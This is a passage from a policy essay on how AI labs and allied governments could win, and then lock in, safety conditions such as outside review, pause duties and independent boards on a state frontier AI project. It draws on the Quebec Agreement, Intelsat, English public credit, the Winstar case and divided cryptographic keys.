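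On 30 July 1942, Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill that its pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little or nothing to bring to a merger. By October, Bush and his colleague James Conant had persuaded Roosevelt to build the bomb without Britain.

Britain then tried withholding its scientists after the Americans stopped sharing several kinds of information, including bomb design. This slowed some American work, but the Americans responded by ending all exchange. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, Churchill (1943) complained on 16 February that the War Department wanted British results while refusing to share its own. The US State Department's *List of papers* for the following two months shows repeated British requests, to which Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins mostly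 replied that he would answer later.

The delay hurt Britain much more than the United States. British planners estimated that their own bomb program would need 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and would probably finish too late to affect the war in Europe. According to the historian Andrew Brown, Anderson told Churchill that such construction was out of the question in wartime Britain.

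Britain still had a few people the Americans wanted. By March 1943, Bush and Conant had decided that help from James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, and one or two others would justify the risk of showing them weapon designs. Roosevelt also wanted things unrelated to physics, and Lee argues that he restored the partnership in return for Churchill's agreement that an American would command the Normandy landings.

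The two leaders signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August. Its preamble, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), says that pooling "British and American brains and resources" might produce a bomb sooner. Neither country would use the bomb on the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it on anyone else or share information about it. A Combined Policy Committee with American, British and Canadian members would oversee the work. In return, Britain let the American president decide how far it could exploit atomic energy commercially after the war.

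The consent clause seems a large concession for the help of a few dozen scientists, but it probably looked small in 1943, when no bomb existed and the two countries were fighting the same enemies. The clause troubled Secretary of War Henry Stimson, but Congress did not know about it and so could not object.

Britain had a veto over the use of the atomic bomb, but it consented. On 30 April 1945, its military representative in Washington told London that the Americans would soon need an answer. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, describes an uneventful process in which Churchill and Anderson discussed the proper form for giving consent. Churchill initialed the consent on 1 July, and the Combined Policy Committee recorded it three days later. He had a formal right to ask for the demonstration or warning that Franck and Szilard were then seeking, but he attached no such condition.

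### How Britain lost its veto

The partnership broke down soon after Japan surrendered. In November 1945, President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers promised "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. A longer paper by General Groves and Anderson replaced consent with consultation, but Secretary of War Robert Patterson told the Combined Policy Committee that it was only a preliminary working paper, according to minutes published by the US State Department. In April 1946, Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that the November promise did not oblige the United States to help Britain build an atomic plant.

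The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which American scientists had helped shape, barred most exchange with foreign countries. Some British scientists lost access to papers they had written days earlier. Members of Congress did not know that Roosevelt had promised Churchill in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war. Officials could not find the American copy of the agreement because someone had apparently misfiled it among papers about naval equipment.

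By 1947, Britain's strongest source of leverage over the United States was uranium. The two countries jointly bought the best ore, which came from a mine in the Belgian Congo. All of it had gone to the United States during the war, but in 1946 they agreed to divide it equally. Britain was then stockpiling ore that its young atomic program could not yet use, while American weapons plants were short of it. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) records officials planning talks with the British and Canadians partly to get more ore.

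But Britain was nearly out of dollars and needed American aid under the Marshall Plan. When members of Congress learned of the consent clause in May 1947, many were furious. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* describes a meeting on the atomic agreements and the aid program at which Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper raised the clause. Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett explained that the British had wanted it partly because they feared what would happen to Britain if the United States used the bomb in a European war.

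Under an arrangement of 7 January 1948, Britain gave up the clause and let the United States have all the Congo's ore for two years in return for information in a limited number of technical areas. Lovett's draft remarks to Congress's atomic energy committee, which the US State Department has published, express satisfaction that "all embarrassing political provisions" had gone.

Britain had leverage in 1947 because the United States would need about a decade to develop large uranium mines of its own. But Britain stood to lose more from a quarrel, and its ministers, who had decided that January to build a British bomb, wanted technical help with it more than they wanted a veto over the American one. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 Congress changed the law to allow close cooperation again. Britain's own weapons won it this renewed access, but it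 did not regain its earlier veto.

A narrower British condition lasted longer. In January 1952, the British and American governments announced that using American air bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision." This covered only the bases in Britain, but Britain still controlled that territory, and successive governments have reaffirmed the understanding.

### Intelsat

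Partners in Intelsat, another American-led project, gained influence as it grew. Intelsat was an international organization that ran communications satellites, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, mentions it as a possible analogy for an allied AI project.

When eleven countries signed Intelsat's interim terms in August 1964, the United States was far ahead in satellite technology. Comsat, the American company that represented the United States, managed the system and held 61% of the votes. New members could not reduce that share below 50.6%. But Comsat needed the support of partners holding another 12.5% of the votes to decide important questions. The terms also called for a report by January 1969 on what should replace them.

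Talks on permanent terms opened in Washington in February 1969 and lasted more than two years. Countries began signing the agreement in August 1971. It capped any member's vote on the governing board at 40%, gave each government an equal vote in a new assembly, and phased out Comsat's role as manager.

The partners' position had improved because the United States needed them more each year. A satellite call from New York to Paris required a ground station in France and a French telephone authority willing to connect it, and no American investment could replace either. Dozens of countries had joined, and their share of the traffic was growing. Some partners also had possible alternatives. France and West Germany had agreed in 1967 to build their own satellite, and the Soviet Union had proposed a rival network.

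The scheduled renegotiation helped the partners use this strength by putting the question of control on the agenda at a good moment for them. It did not force the United States to accept anything, because the interim terms stayed in effect until members agreed on new ones.

The United States lost little by conceding, since it kept the largest vote and its firms still built most of the satellites. It would probably see a limit on training frontier AI as a much bigger concession. An AI project could also keep all its computers on American soil, whereas the satellite system needed ground stations abroad. But the project would need new chips, and most of those still come from abroad.

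### What allies could withhold from an AI project

The table sets out the main things allies supply. The replacement times are rough estimates based on how long comparable efforts have taken.

| Supply | How concentrated it is | Replacement time | American countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the most advanced ones and sold 48 in 2025 | 5 to 10 years | Withhold American-made parts; fund rival designs |
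| Chip fabrication | Taiwan's TSMC earned about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 | 3 to 5 years | Plants in Arizona and Texas; tariffs; control of design software |
| High-bandwidth memory | Two South Korean firms made about four fifths in late 2025 | 2 to 4 years | Expand the American firm Micron; restrict Korean plants in China |
| Chip materials | Japanese firms make most advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print chips | 1 to 4 years | Qualify other suppliers |
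| Data-center sites and power | The United States had about three quarters of AI supercomputing capacity in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate | 1 to 3 years | Build at home or in the Gulf |
| Intelligence | A few close partners, especially Britain | Years for some sources | Withhold American intelligence |
| Researchers | Many countries | Months | Higher pay and easier visas |

China has tried harder than any other country to copy ASML's machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest features on a chip. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype, that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The United States would start from a better position than China, because ASML makes its light sources in San Diego and American startups are developing alternatives. The United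 States could also refuse to export ASML's light sources, which would stop the company from building machines for anyone.

If the Dutch government refused to let new chip-printing machines be sold, it would do little harm at first, because chipmakers would keep the ones they have. Refusing to let those machines be maintained would work much faster. But most of the machines that print America's AI chips are in Taiwan, so the Dutch government would have to hurt Taiwan to put pressure on Washington.

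Taiwan's position is stronger because TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors, including those designed by Nvidia and Google. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, using an older process than its newest one in Taiwan. In January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States under a deal that lowered tariffs. Belfield expected TSMC to keep its most advanced capacity in Taiwan, which would preserve some of the island's leverage. Intel and Samsung can make advanced chips in the United States, but moving a design to another manufacturer usually takes a year or more.

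Electricity gives allies much less leverage. In March 2025, Ontario added a 25% surcharge to the power it sells to three American states. Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminum, and Ontario suspended the surcharge the next day in return for a meeting. An ally that hosts a data center for the project would have more influence over that site, as Britain does over American air bases on its soil, but Washington could keep its most sensitive work in the United States.

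Withholding intelligence has a mixed record too. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. The strikes continued. When the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal within about a week. Allied intelligence about foreign rivals and spies would be useful to an AI project, but the project could train a model without it.

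Governments also have little control over their researchers, who can usually move to California. Britain's AI Security Institute has an unusual group of testers who evaluate frontier models, but an American project could hire some of them.

Chips therefore offer the longest-lasting leverage. Suppose that in the running example, the American government loses only 0.5 a month without access to new chips, because it can keep using the ones it has, but needs 60 months to find a substitute. Consent is still worth 30 on the first day. Chip-supplying allies that captured half of that value could obtain a binding board as late as month 20 and a duty to pause as late as month 40. When the state could find a substitute in 12 months, the deadline for obtaining the duty to pause was month 8.

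China has shown that withholding supplies can work against Washington. It controls most of the world's processing of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and in 2025 it restricted their export. That autumn, the United States put a one-year hold on a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of companies' subsidiaries. China also suspended some of its own controls. But China does not rely on the United States for its defense, and it wanted relief from trade restrictions.

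### Access or safety

The allies with the most to withhold have asked mainly for commercial terms. Taiwan negotiated over tariffs and investment in January 2026, as Japan and South Korea had in 2025. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership with Japan, South Korea, Britain and others to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Its members discuss investment and how to protect technology from rivals, but none is known to have demanded a limit on what the United States may build.

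Officials who negotiate about chips usually work for trade or industry ministries, and a government can show voters a lower tariff much more easily than a reduced risk of catastrophe. These officials may also think a government takeover of the American labs is too remote to bargain over.

Britain is the clearest example of an ally asking for safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham began presenting the country as an honest broker for a global agreement in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

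- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The third guardrail resembles the outside audits that the White House Accord asks of companies. That guardrail could become a safety condition if the compact defined "developers" to include governments and their contractors, and the United States accepted it in return for something it needed.

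Britain has not said what it would withhold if Washington refused. Burnham has instead offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and to other countries. This may be right, since better testing makes everyone safer, but it repeats the choice Britain made when it sent Tizard to Washington in 1940. The government has also put international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A domestic law requiring independent checks would at least give the government something to enforce against companies operating in Britain.

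A neutral mediator also finds it hard to threaten either side. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, which gives each of them a chance to weaken the text. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

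The European Union has gone further in regulating companies and can threaten to keep them out of its large market. But a military project would not need European customers, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

### A shared project

Belfield instead proposes that allies help run the project. Governments including Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Canada would join the United States and leading AI companies in a public-private partnership to build very large computing clusters and train frontier models. The partnership would start with a pilot and gradually absorb other frontier projects. Belfield models it on the F-35 fighter program, which gave partners different levels of access depending on how much they paid.

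The United States would gain money, chips, energy and talent from the partnership. Belfield thinks the partnership would also be safer than a purely national project. The partnership's lead over China would reduce the pressure to hurry, and its members would have to share evidence about risks before making decisions. One leader would find it harder to misuse a model in secret, and rivals might have less reason to fear a surprise attack. Belfield ranks the partnership above private and national projects on safety and legitimacy but below both on feasibility.

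Allies would have little formal power in this arrangement. Belfield expects that Washington would notify and consult them but make the decisions itself, because the United States could be outvoted under majority voting, and requiring consensus could produce gridlock. The clusters would be in the United States, under American security. Allies could raise concerns and withdraw if Washington ignored them.

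That right to withdraw would give allies less leverage each year. Once they had paid for a cluster in Texas and supplied its chips, they could not take either home, and they would face the same obsolescing bargain as a company that has built a mine. Allies could also be expelled despite their contributions. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019 for buying a Russian air defense system, although Turkish firms made about 1,000 parts for the aircraft. Replacing those suppliers took until about 2022, but production continued because the United States kept buying Turkish parts in the meantime.

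Allies could improve their position by keeping some of the chips or clusters in their own countries. Belfield also describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. The countries that make the chips would be well placed to insist on this feature. Allies would have to secure either arrangement before the main investment, while they could still refuse to join.

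Allied governments might also threaten to build a project without the United States. Belfield imagines one that combines Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024, the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years, which might have provided a start. However, Nvidia and most other leading chip designers are American, as are the companies that run most of the world's large AI clusters. Belfield calls the project a second-best alternative, and it would probably take years to produce a competitive model. The threat could still be useful in bargaining if carrying it out would make an all-American project slower or more expensive.

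### Why allies hesitate

The most serious obstacle is allies' dependence on American military protection. Bargainers who would lose a lot by walking away get less, and an ally that might lose this protection has more at stake than any lab. Belfield doubts that East Asian allies could replace it themselves, or that Britain or France would extend their nuclear umbrellas to East Asia.

How much this matters depends on whether Washington would carry out the threat. A threat to abandon Taiwan is less believable than it first appears, because doing so would put the chips that the project needs within China's reach. Washington can also make threats that are easier to carry out, such as tariffs. In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, then dropped them four days later. The Europeans had prepared to retaliate and stock markets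 had fallen, though it is hard to know which mattered more. A modest request, such as access to safety tests for allied inspectors, would give Washington less reason to make such threats than a demand for a veto over training.

Rivalry among allies is a more ordinary problem. During the Second World War, Britain secretly promised to share nuclear information with France in return for the use of French patents. When the Americans objected in 1944, Britain protected its partnership with them by breaking that promise. Today, if the Dutch or Japanese government held out for a pause rule, South Korea could drop the same demand in exchange for a tariff cut.

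Governments are at least free to agree on common terms. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that countries outside the two AI superpowers increasingly see the need to cooperate. But the writer Sebastian Mallaby argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe will have to follow the American lead. He may be right as long as Britain makes most of the safety demands while other countries control most of the supplies. For a joint position, Britain would have to contribute tests, and the chipmaking countries would have to make some future supply depend on the results.

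Threats can also encourage the buyer to find other suppliers. In July 2019, Japan tightened controls on three chip materials sold to South Korea. South Korean imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, one of the three, fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2022 as companies turned to other sources. They still bought most of their photoresist from Japan, so even a determined effort did not end their dependence quickly. Similarly, America's refusal to share atomic information with Britain strengthened the case for a separate British bomb.

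However, the United States is already paying to make more of its own chips, so allies will lose some leverage even if they never use it. Attaching a condition to new help would provoke less of a reaction than threatening to cut off existing supplies. For example, a government approving its companies' next large investment in American chip plants could ask that its inspectors see the safety evidence for any state project using the chips. Washington could refuse and keep its existing supply, but it might have to wait longer for the new plants.

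## Making conditions last after the leverage is gone

A lab that wins a pause rule at the start of a consolidation will care about it most a few years later, when the project may no longer need the lab. Because of this commitment problem, the lab should use some of its early leverage to get a mechanism that locks in the rule, as well as the rule.

The strength of a device depends on who must agree before the state can drop the condition, and on how long that takes. It also depends on whether officials can make the condition useless while leaving it formally in force. They often can, for example by not appointing anyone to enforce it.

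### How the English crown learned to borrow

In 1617, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded a renewal. He then stopped paying interest, and the lenders were not repaid until 1628. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) contrasts this with the period after the revolution of 1688, when lenders became willing to lend the crown far more.

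Kings always had some reason to repay their lenders, since they might want to borrow again. North and Weingast argue that this incentive was too weak in two situations. Once a king had found a new lender, he could cheat the old one and still borrow. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants began lending on a larger scale. A king who might lose his throne in a war also cared little about his credit ten years later. A state AI project could face the first situation if it found a new supplier, and the second if it feared that a rival country was about to overtake it.

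After 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise new taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. For each new long-term loan, Parliament set aside a specific tax to pay the interest. It also gained the right to audit spending. In 1694, a group of lenders became the Bank of England, which handled the government's loan accounts. If the government had stopped paying interest to the Bank, the Bank would have had to stop making payments, which would have quickly hurt the government too.

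Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast argue that this happened because wealthy people now had representatives who could block a default. Parliament had also just removed a king, which made it dangerous for the next one to ignore the new rules.

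Critics think this gives divided power too much credit. Sussman and Yafeh's *Constitutions and Commitment*, a later paper that borrows the title, found that lenders kept charging Britain a high risk premium for decades after 1688. Stasavage's *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (2002) argues that giving more people a veto protects a promise only if at least one of them sides with those who received it. Most members of both houses of Parliament were landowners, who might have gained from a default because taxes on land helped to pay the interest. On this account, lenders were safe because they belonged to the Whig party, whose landowners supported them on debt in return for their support on religion and foreign policy.

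The election of 1710 supports Stasavage's view. The rival Tory party won a landslide in the House of Commons, and between July and early November the Bank's share price fell by 20%. The government had to pay more to borrow, although the constitution had not changed. The next year it converted short-term navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company, whether or not their holders agreed. Stasavage estimates, from a small number of loans, that interest rates were about two percentage points higher when Tories controlled both houses than when Whigs did.

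If Stasavage is right, a safety condition that only Congress can repeal offers little protection when both chambers want the project to go faster. Its supporters need lasting allies there, as the lenders had among the Whigs. Stasavage also argues that once the Bank handled the government's payments, lenders needed only one friendly veto holder, because a default that nobody acted to prevent would have paralyzed the government. Similarly, a safety condition is much stronger if the project has to stop when officials can't agree and do nothing.

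### Cooperation in stages

The Bank could protect lenders partly because the government kept needing it. A lab can create a similar need by handing over its knowledge in stages.

Suppose a lab agrees to transfer its training methods in four stages, one every three months starting on the first day. In return, the project accepts an outside review before each large training run. Each remaining stage is worth 30 to the state, and dropping the review would save it 6. If the state drops the review, the lab will withhold the remaining stages. The state would lose 120 by doing so before the first stage and 30 before the last. Once the state receives the last stage in month 9, it can save 6 and lose nothing by dropping the review, so it does.

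Both sides can foresee that the state will end the review once the lab delivers the last stage, and this could ruin the deal from the start. By strict logic, no lab gets a lasting review. Suppose the lab earns a profit of 5 on each of four stages. If its managers would give up more than 5 to avoid helping an unreviewed project, they will refuse to deliver the fourth stage, because the review would end as soon as they did. That makes the third stage the last one, so they refuse that too, and so on back to the first. If they would give up less than 5, they will deliver the fourth stage. But they would also keep delivering if the state dropped the review early, so the state has no reason to keep it.

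The deal can survive if an open breach would hurt the lab more than knowing that the review will eventually end. Suppose the lab's engineers would resign if it kept supplying the project after the state broke its promise, so that each delivery after a breach would do the lab 8 units of harm. Knowing that the review will end does only 3 units of harm per stage. On net, the lab then gains 2 from each delivery while the state keeps its word but would lose 3 from each delivery after a breach. This makes its threat to stop credible, and the review lasts until the fourth stage. Resignation letters like Bacher's could have this effect.

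Uncertainty about the other player can also sustain cooperation. In 1982, David Kreps and three colleagues showed that two rational players can cooperate for most of a similar game with a fixed last round if one slightly suspects that the other will always answer cheating with cheating. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker tested such games on people in the 1980s. Experienced players usually cooperated until near the end, but began to cheat earlier as they played more games.

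A lab does better still if nobody knows which stage will be the last. Suppose that after each new model or security update, there is some chance that the state will need another one, also worth 30. Even if officials think only about the next update, they will keep the review as long as that chance is above 20%, since a fifth of 30 is 6. Neither side can reason backward from a known final stage, either. Chips, security updates and new models fit this pattern better than a transfer of methods, which people have to teach only once.

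The state can break an arrangement of this kind in a day, without anyone else's agreement. It will be tempted to do so once it finds a substitute, as Edward I did. If a rival offers an update worth 27, the lab's own is worth only 3 more, so the review is no longer safe even if the state is certain to need another update. A lab that relies on continuing to supply updates also has to keep making the project more capable, which may increase the danger it is worried about.

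### Laws and the people who enforce them

A statute is much harder to undo. Congress normally needs months to repeal one, though it can put a repeal into an urgent spending bill and pass it within days. But a president can often dismiss the people who enforce a statute without changing the statute itself.

The Supreme Court made this easier in June 2026. President Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court ruled 6 to 3 that this protection was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 precedent. It held that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise executive power at will.

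This is a serious problem for the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed in 2025. Deciding whether a federal project may train a model looks like executive power, so a president could probably fire the members before a vote. The Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who have no executive power from being fired. A board that only inspected the project and reported to Congress might qualify for that protection, but it could not stop the project from training a model.

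The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it voted 5 to 4 to let Governor Lisa Cook keep her job during her lawsuit against the president. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* (2026) that the Court relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress had designed to be independent of the president. An AI board would have no such history.

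A president can also disable a board by leaving its seats empty, as happened to one of the boards Hastings-Woodhouse uses as models. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the five-seat board had dropped to two members in January 2025, one short of a quorum. One of the two left in October, leaving only Patricia Lee, according to Shetty's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025).

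The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board would lose even its power to issue formal recommendations that the Energy Department must answer. Congress had not repealed anything, and the weapons plants kept running.

An AI law could reverse the effect of a vacancy by banning any training run above a certain size unless four board members, each confirmed by the Senate, had approved it in writing. Firing the board would then stop the project until the Senate confirmed new members. The law that lets presidents appoint acting officials does not cover most boards of this kind. The president could still nominate people who approve everything, and a friendly Senate could confirm them, so this provision too depends on having allies in the Senate. The administration might also argue in court that the ban interferes with the president's command of the armed forces.

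Someone also has to be able to sue if officials ignore the law. Federal courts hear suits only from those who have suffered a concrete injury, and a lab that has already left the project may not have suffered one. The law could help by giving particular companies or allied governments a right that officials would violate by skipping a review, such as a right to see its results, though courts might not accept this as grounds to sue.

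### Money and expiry dates

Congress can release a project's money in installments, each available only after outside reviewers certify the next training run. Congress then doesn't need to win a vote to stop the project, because the money runs out if the reviewers withhold certification. Officials who spend money that Congress has withheld can face criminal charges, although apparently nobody has ever been prosecuted for it. The president needs a new spending law to remove the requirement, but Congress can pass one in days when a deadline is near.

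Making funding depend on certification fails if the official who certifies also wants the money. In 1981, Congress required President Reagan to certify every six months that El Salvador's government was making a serious effort to respect human rights, or military aid would stop. Reagan signed the first certification in January 1982, the day after American newspapers reported that Salvadoran soldiers had massacred hundreds of villagers at El Mozote. He certified progress three more times and in late 1983 vetoed a bill that would have extended the requirement. Officials can also move the work to another budget, as they did with parts of Total Information Awareness.

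Cutting off money can also weaken oversight before it stops the work. After the long government shutdown of autumn 2025, *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (Lee, 2026) advised the Energy Department to keep enough federal safety staff on duty in any future shutdown, because contractors may keep working at nuclear sites. An AI project could have the same problem if a private company paid for its computers while the government paid for its inspectors. The law could prevent this by funding the inspectors several years in advance and requiring AI training to stop whenever they are absent.

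An expiry date is another way to make the state seek consent again. If the project's legal powers lapse every two years, legislators can demand that officials restore any condition they have ignored. But Congress needs only an ordinary law to extend the powers, and it often passes such extensions with little debate, as it did with the Defense Production Act in 2026. The conditions should have no expiry date, because otherwise officials could just wait for them to lapse. Intelsat's experience suggests that a scheduled review helps the weaker side most if that side is becoming more important, which is probably truer of chipmaking allies than of a lab that has handed over its methods.

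### Contracts with the government

A lab may not be able to get a safety condition written into law, but it can ask for one in its contract. That condition may not last, because the government can legally end most of its contracts whenever it likes.

This power, called termination for convenience, grew out of measures the government took around the Civil War to avoid paying for supplies it no longer needed once the fighting stopped, according to the Congressional Research Service. Holland & Knight (2010) notes that most of the government's direct contracts must now include a clause granting it. Beauregard explains in *Termination for Convenience as Breach of a Government Contract* that without such a clause, the government would breach a contract by ending it early and would owe the company its lost profits. With the clause, ending the contract is generally not a breach, and the company generally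 cannot recover those profits (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The company usually gets its costs and a profit on the work already done.

The government may not use the termination clause in bad faith, such as just to get a better price elsewhere. But GAO notes that the company must prove bad faith with clear and convincing evidence, and that courts have generally upheld the government's right to terminate. The government could therefore probably escape a pause rule by ending the whole contract, and keep what the lab had delivered. The Pentagon often buys AI prototypes under agreements outside the standard purchasing rules. A lab with enough leverage could ask for one of these agreements without the clause, or at least for a term that makes the government return or delete the model if it ends the contract.

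Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government also does not owe damages for breaking a contract when a general public measure of its own prevents it from performing. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the government had sold silk to a buyer and delivered it late because of its own embargo on silk shipments. The Supreme Court ruled that the government did not owe the buyer damages. The earlier case *Wilson v. United States* had applied the same rule to actions by the president's officials as well as to laws.

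The rule matters for AI because a president might take control of chips or computing power nationwide. In *Gothwaite v. United States*, the Court of Claims held that the government was not liable for the effects of its Second World War system for allocating scarce materials. Suppose a project had promised to reserve a tenth of its computers for safety tests, and a national priority order then assigned those computers to the military. The government might owe the lab nothing. An order aimed only at that lab's contract would be harder to defend.

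The best precedent for a lab comes from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Hundreds of savings institutions, known as thrifts, were failing, and the federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to repay everyone. Regulators persuaded healthier institutions to take over the failing ones, in more than 300 mergers between 1980 and 1986. The regulators had little cash to offer, so they promised favorable accounting. A buyer could count part of the difference between what it paid and what the failed thrift was worth toward its legally required reserves.

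In 1989 Congress banned this accounting. Regulators then seized and liquidated two thrifts that no longer met the reserve rules. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed damages to both, and to a third thrift that had not been seized. Congress had been free to change the rules, but the Court treated the promise as an agreement that the government would bear the loss if it did.

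The thrifts were in much the same position as a lab that helps a state project in return for a safety rule. They had already taken over the failing institutions when the government broke its promise, so they could no longer withhold their help. They received money years later because of *Winstar*, but the accounting rule did not come back. The third thrift, Glendale Federal, had survived by raising private capital. Its award of about $381 million became final in 2004, fifteen years after Congress changed the law.

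A lab might not win damages if the government broke the contract. A court can work out what a bank lost when its reserves disappeared, but a lab may have no measurable loss when a project skips a safety review. Courts also generally will not order the government to carry out a contract. The two sides could agree in advance on what the government must pay for a breach, but courts can refuse to enforce the sum if it looks more like a punishment than an estimate of the loss. A lab would do better to tie the payment to something with a price, such as the license fee for its model. The government could pay a much lower fee as long as the reviews continued, and the full fee if they stopped. The contract should also state clearly that the government bears the risk of any change in the law, because that allocation of risk decided *Winstar*.

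### Keys, partners and publicity

The parties could also make it technically impossible for one of them to act alone. For instance, a project might encrypt its model weights and divide the key among the president's office, the outside board and an allied government. With a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the project can set how many holders must combine their shares to rebuild the key, and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

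In the simplest version, any two holders can open the lock. The key is a secret number. A computer chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that height, then gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can use their points to draw the line and read off the key. One holder can't do this alone, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. In practice, the computer uses whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, which ensures that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

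During the Cold War, Britain and the United States used physical keys in a similar way. From 1959 to 1963, the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles in eastern England. A British officer held the key for launching a missile and an American officer held the key for arming its warhead, so neither country could launch an armed missile without the other's agreement.

Divided keys fail when the people who run the system do not want them. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that until 1977 the Air Force kept the codes meant to prevent unauthorized Minuteman missile launches set to eight zeros, though the Air Force has denied this. AI weights have another weakness, because a computer must decrypt a model to run it, and an engineer with access can then copy it in minutes without asking anyone. Putting the lock on the computing cluster, as with the chips Belfield describes, would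 be safer because the state would have to replace or modify a great deal of hardware to get around it, which could take a year or more.

Allies who own part of a project can hold some of the keys, and they can object if Washington drops a condition. But an agreement between governments is often easier to leave than a statute is to repeal. In 2019, the United States withdrew from a treaty banning certain nuclear missiles after giving six months' notice, without a vote in Congress. Congress also did not vote on the arrangement that replaced the Quebec Agreement. In 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It could do the same for an AI partnership, though a president might challenge such a law.

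The easiest way to help conditions last is to publish them. Voters, staff and future partners can then see what the government promised, and officials can't make the terms secret again. But publication only helps if people learn about a breach and someone then acts on it. The White House Accord is public but has no penalties. In a classified project, officials could drop a condition without telling anyone outside. The reviewers could publish a short statement every month that the condition is still in force, so that a missing statement would be a warning.

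Staff could also report a breach if the law protected them. Federal law protects contractors who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," which might be hard to prove for an AI system that has not yet done any harm. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. For a secret project, the law would also have to specify who may receive the information, such as the congressional intelligence committees.

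### Devices for three conditions

The best device depends on what the condition requires the state to do. The table lists a suggested device for each of three conditions, and the last point at which the condition's supporters could get that device without having to take away something the state already has.

| Condition | Best device | Weak point | Latest moment to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review before training | Money that Congress releases one training run at a time, after the reviewers certify the run | Officials may have other money, or a waiver | The vote on the project's first large budget |
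| A duty to pause at a set threshold | Keys to the computing cluster, divided among the state, the board and an ally | Someone has to measure whether a model has crossed the threshold | Before the state orders the chips and designs the cluster |
| An independent board | A statute that bans large training runs without the board's approval | The president can replace the members if the Senate agrees | The vote on the law that gives the project its powers |

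An outside review suits staged funding because it happens before a definite, expensive event. A pause is different because officials may have to stop a run they have already paid for. The holders of the keys could make the pause automatic by approving computing time for only a week or two at a time, so that training stops unless enough of them renew the approval.

The devices can make up for each other's weaknesses. A president who replaces the board would still need the ally's key, and an ally under pressure over tariffs could point to the American statute. But each one added gives the state another reason to refuse them all, and the lab in the running example has only about two months to secure even the board. A lab with little time should probably start by making training stop by default unless it is approved, because most of the other protections depend on that.

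### When the rule itself is wrong

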